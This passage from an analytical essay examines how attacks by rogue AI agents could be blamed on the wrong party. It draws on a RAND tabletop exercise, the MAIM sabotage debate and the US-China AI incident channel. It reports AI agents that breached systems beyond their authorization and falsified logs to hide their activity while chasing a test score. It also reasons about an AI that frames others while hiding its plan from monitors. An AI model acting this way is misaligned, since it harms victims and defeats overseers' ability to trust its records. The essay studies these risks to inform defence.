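The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help with the same emergency. Waiting for a firm attribution was also unattractive because players feared more attacks, and they said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. In the CSIS game about Russia, doubt about the culprit had pushed players towards milder measures. Fear of another attack has the opposite effect because it makes doing nothing seem more harmful, which lowers the threshold for responding.

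The players also looked for no-regret responses, which would be worth taking whoever turned out to be responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These measures would help against Chinese hackers, terrorists or a runaway AI, but some would be very disruptive. Isolating a data centre cuts off everyone who depends on it, and the players doubted that the government could shut down the riskiest machines without shutting down the rest. Defences built before a crisis come closer to being no-regret, and the players considered such preparation crucial.

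The exercise can't show how often officials would blame the wrong party. Smith and colleagues do not report how many players suspected China, and the second half revealed the same culprit whatever the players had recommended. The players had come to an exercise about artificial general intelligence, often defined as AI that can match people at every intellectual task, so a rogue AI probably occurred to them sooner than it would to officials in a real emergency. Nobody played the Chinese government. RAND's staff chose the main themes from notes of the discussions and made small changes to the scenario between runs.

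RAND's Girven counts 52 runs across nine such scenarios, but more discussions of the same kind would not remove these limits. A more informative study would quickly tell some groups who was responsible and compare their decisions with those of groups left in doubt. Smith and colleagues suggest a step towards this, in which future players might be able to attribute the attack quickly.

### How a misaligned AI could gain from a false accusation

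Smith and colleagues do not suggest that the agents in their scenario tried to frame anyone. But a misaligned AI could gain if people blamed someone else for what it did. The argument has four steps:

1. The AI causes serious harm.
2. The evidence leaves its origin unclear, either because people could have ordered the same attack or because the AI has altered the records.
3. Responders suspect someone else.
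4. The resulting delay or quarrel gives the AI more time, or divides those who could have stopped it together.

There is good evidence that AI agents can cause harm nobody ordered. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Neither incident caused harm close to the scale of the deaths in RAND's scenario.

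The independent investigators found narrower tampering with records than VOA reported. VOA, citing Reuters, says that the agents at Hugging Face tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. The agents were trying to get a better test score, not to make anyone else look guilty, though the ability to alter records could be used for either purpose.

An attack can also be ambiguous without any tampering, because governments and criminals use AI agents too. Suppose officials initially think there is a 60 per cent chance that China ordered an attack, a 30 per cent chance that terrorists did, and a 10 per cent chance that an AI acted on its own. They then discover that AI agents carried it out. Suppose this discovery was certain if an AI acted on its own, 50 per cent likely if China ordered the attack, and 20 per cent likely if terrorists did. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an AI acted on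 its own rises to 22 per cent, but the chance that China ordered the attack also rises, to 65 per cent. If an AI did act on its own, the officials have become more confident in the wrong culprit after learning something true.

Responders sometimes first suspect the wrong party, as Hugging Face did when it assumed an outside attacker was responsible. That mistake lasted only days, and nobody has documented a longer one of this kind.

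The weakest step in the argument is the one from suspicion among the victims to an advantage for the AI. OpenAI's agents did more damage before the company connected them to Hugging Face, which shows that delay can let harm continue. But no known AI has benefited from a quarrel between its victims, so the evidence for this step comes from human cases. The Japanese army, for example, used the League of Nations' long inquiry to finish occupying Manchuria.

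### Planning the blame or merely benefiting from it

None of the four steps requires the AI to think about blame. In the Gulf of Tonkin case, American officials made a false accusation although nobody had forged evidence. People could blame China for an AI's attack in the same way, because they already feared China and the evidence didn't rule China out.

An AI that planned to frame someone else would also have to predict whom the responders would suspect, produce clues that fitted that suspect, and hide the plan from a developer who might be reading its reasoning. The Hugging Face investigation found no such plan, and the RAND exercise was not designed to look for one. Researchers could test for this directly by putting agents in a simulated network where they would gain if investigators suspected someone else, and counting how often the agents planted clues. Without such results, deliberate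 framing by an AI is conjecture, while accidental misattribution would go only slightly beyond what has already happened.

Developers might catch an agent's planned deception by monitoring its reasoning and actions, but this would not stop a false accusation that comes entirely from human suspicion. Preventing that would require better evidence or more patient responders.

### A state, a company or a party as the suspect

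Wrongly blaming a rival state would damage the response most. A rival has the means and often a motive, and its denial would count for little, since guilty governments also deny attacks. The accusation would also drive away a government whose help might be essential. The RAND players' answers support this, though they show only what the players said they would want to do. Likewise, if an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital or power grid, Beijing might reasonably suspect Washington.

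A rival company would be a more likely suspect if the target were an AI developer and the attack looked like theft or sabotage. Such an accusation probably wouldn't start a war, but it could hinder the investigation. AI companies hold many of the records that could identify an AI agent, and if they suspected one another, they might follow legal advice to stop sharing them. Each company can also clear only its own models, so honest denials could leave everyone suspecting whichever company had not yet replied. All of this is conjecture.

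Governments may also prefer some culprits to others. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. Acting against the company meant admitting the government's own failure. A government in that position would have a reason to prefer a foreign culprit.

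Blaming a political faction would mainly divide the public. Some Americans came to suspect the FBI of encouraging the attack on the Capitol, so people might also believe that their opponents had staged an AI's attack. The surveys on party loyalty make this plausible, but none tested it. Even if voters agreed that an AI had acted on its own, they could still blame the other party for regulating the industry too little or weakening the country's defences. This quarrel would help the AI only if the response needed public support or a vote in the legislature, and an official with the power to disconnect a data centre wouldn't have to wait for either.

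### Logs, exposed forgeries and overreaction

The most practical objection is that the developer's logs would quickly settle who was responsible, as OpenAI's records helped to do in the Hugging Face case. But the developer has to check its logs and share what it finds. In the European exercises, Shamir and colleagues found that governments depended on whatever information the developer chose to share. If the AI runs on a stolen or freely downloadable model, the developer has no record of what it does.

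A foreign government may also refuse to believe the logs. Beijing would have little reason to trust an American company's records if they cleared the American government. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is unclear how one government could assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country.

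Investigators have exposed many false flags, including the one in Olympic Destroyer, but nobody can count those that succeeded. An AI acting alone would leave none of the human traces, such as emails and accounts, that supported the American case against the Russian officers. That absence could be useful evidence, because an intelligence service that watched China's military hackers closely and found no sign of an operation would have good reason to doubt that China was responsible. A similar absence was the best evidence that the second Tonkin attack never happened.

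A very capable AI might not need anyone else to take the blame. By the second half of the RAND exercise, the agents had spread so far that many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. A weak AI couldn't carry out the deception. Planned misattribution is therefore most useful to an AI that can deceive investigators but that governments could still stop by acting together. Nobody knows how long AI systems would remain at that level of capability. Accidental misattribution needs no skill from the AI, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

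Suspicion of the wrong party may also backfire on the AI by provoking a stronger response. A government that feared a Chinese attack might disconnect networks, shut down data centres and search its computers for intruders, which could hurt a rogue AI more than a slow, accurate inquiry would. Sending ships to the Taiwan Strait would not hurt the AI, because it would not affect the computers the AI runs on. No-regret measures are valuable partly because they reach those computers without requiring agreement on the culprit. An AI that understood this might prefer that nobody noticed an attack.

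### Sabotage as a way to deter AI projects

Some strategists expect governments to attack one another's AI projects, which would create many more incidents that could be misattributed. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a great power, fearing for its own survival, would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

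Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. The claims are that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, that China therefore attacks American projects severely enough to delay them by at least six months, and that the United States then backs down to avoid a world war. Delaney puts the probabilities at about 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each assuming that the earlier claims are true, so the chance that all three are true is about 25 per cent. Delaney presents these figures as one analyst's estimates.

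Delaney's list of possible attacks runs from hacking a training run to nuclear strikes, with the milder ones more likely. Near the mild end is unattributed sabotage, such as secretly hiring American criminals to cut a data centre's cables. Delaney otherwise says little about attribution, but the theory depends on it. Critics object that neither side would know which step in AI development would trigger an attack, and Delaney answers that gradual escalation could show the other side where the limits lie. Unattributed sabotage can't do that unless the victim works out who did it and why. Open sabotage would make the message clear but invite retaliation. A saboteur might avoid both problems by explaining its actions to the victim in private. Both governments would then know the truth without having to admit it, much as Washington and Moscow kept quiet about the Soviet pilots in Korea.

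A policy of sabotage would also make China the obvious suspect whenever an American AI project went wrong. In Baliga and colleagues' model, one aggressive suspect draws suspicion away from all the others. A rival company, a domestic activist or the AI itself could therefore escape blame, and an ordinary electrical fault could be overlooked. Delaney notes that China might hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, to stop the United States from trusting it. If the model later misbehaved, officials would have to decide whether China had tampered with it or the developer had trained it badly. The developer would have an interest in blaming China, and any fault in the training might go unfixed during the dispute.

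### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Players in all four RAND groups thought cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI. They wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before a crisis. On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi in Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China confirmed the agreement in similar terms.

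By late November there was no public sign that the channel was working. In a speech that Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described it as something the governments were establishing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that officials had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such promise in any written statement from the talks. The governments had set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News.

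A channel can pass on only what a government knows. Paul Triolo, an adviser on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to require its AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree which ones to report to each other. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, then even with a perfect hotline, Washington could honestly have told Beijing only that it did not know who was responsible until OpenAI recognised its own agents.

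An early warning would be more convincing than a denial after an accusation, but a government could also send a false one to disguise a deliberate attack as an accident. If a government would send a warning in 80 per cent of real accidents and 20 per cent of its deliberate attacks, a warning would multiply the odds that the attack was an accident by four, which might not convince a recipient that was already suspicious. The warning would be more convincing if it included the addresses, passwords and technical details needed to stop the agents, because a deliberate attacker would be reluctant to share them. The recipient could also use these details to protect itself, even if it remained unsure about the motive.

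The channel would also have to stay open during a crisis. Beijing suspended an earlier hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023, but used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Their defence officials began separate talks on crisis communication in early November 2026. Players in one of the RAND groups warned that a rogue AI might already have compromised the telecommunications networks, so officials would need a secure line that did not depend on those networks. Neither government has publicly addressed this problem.
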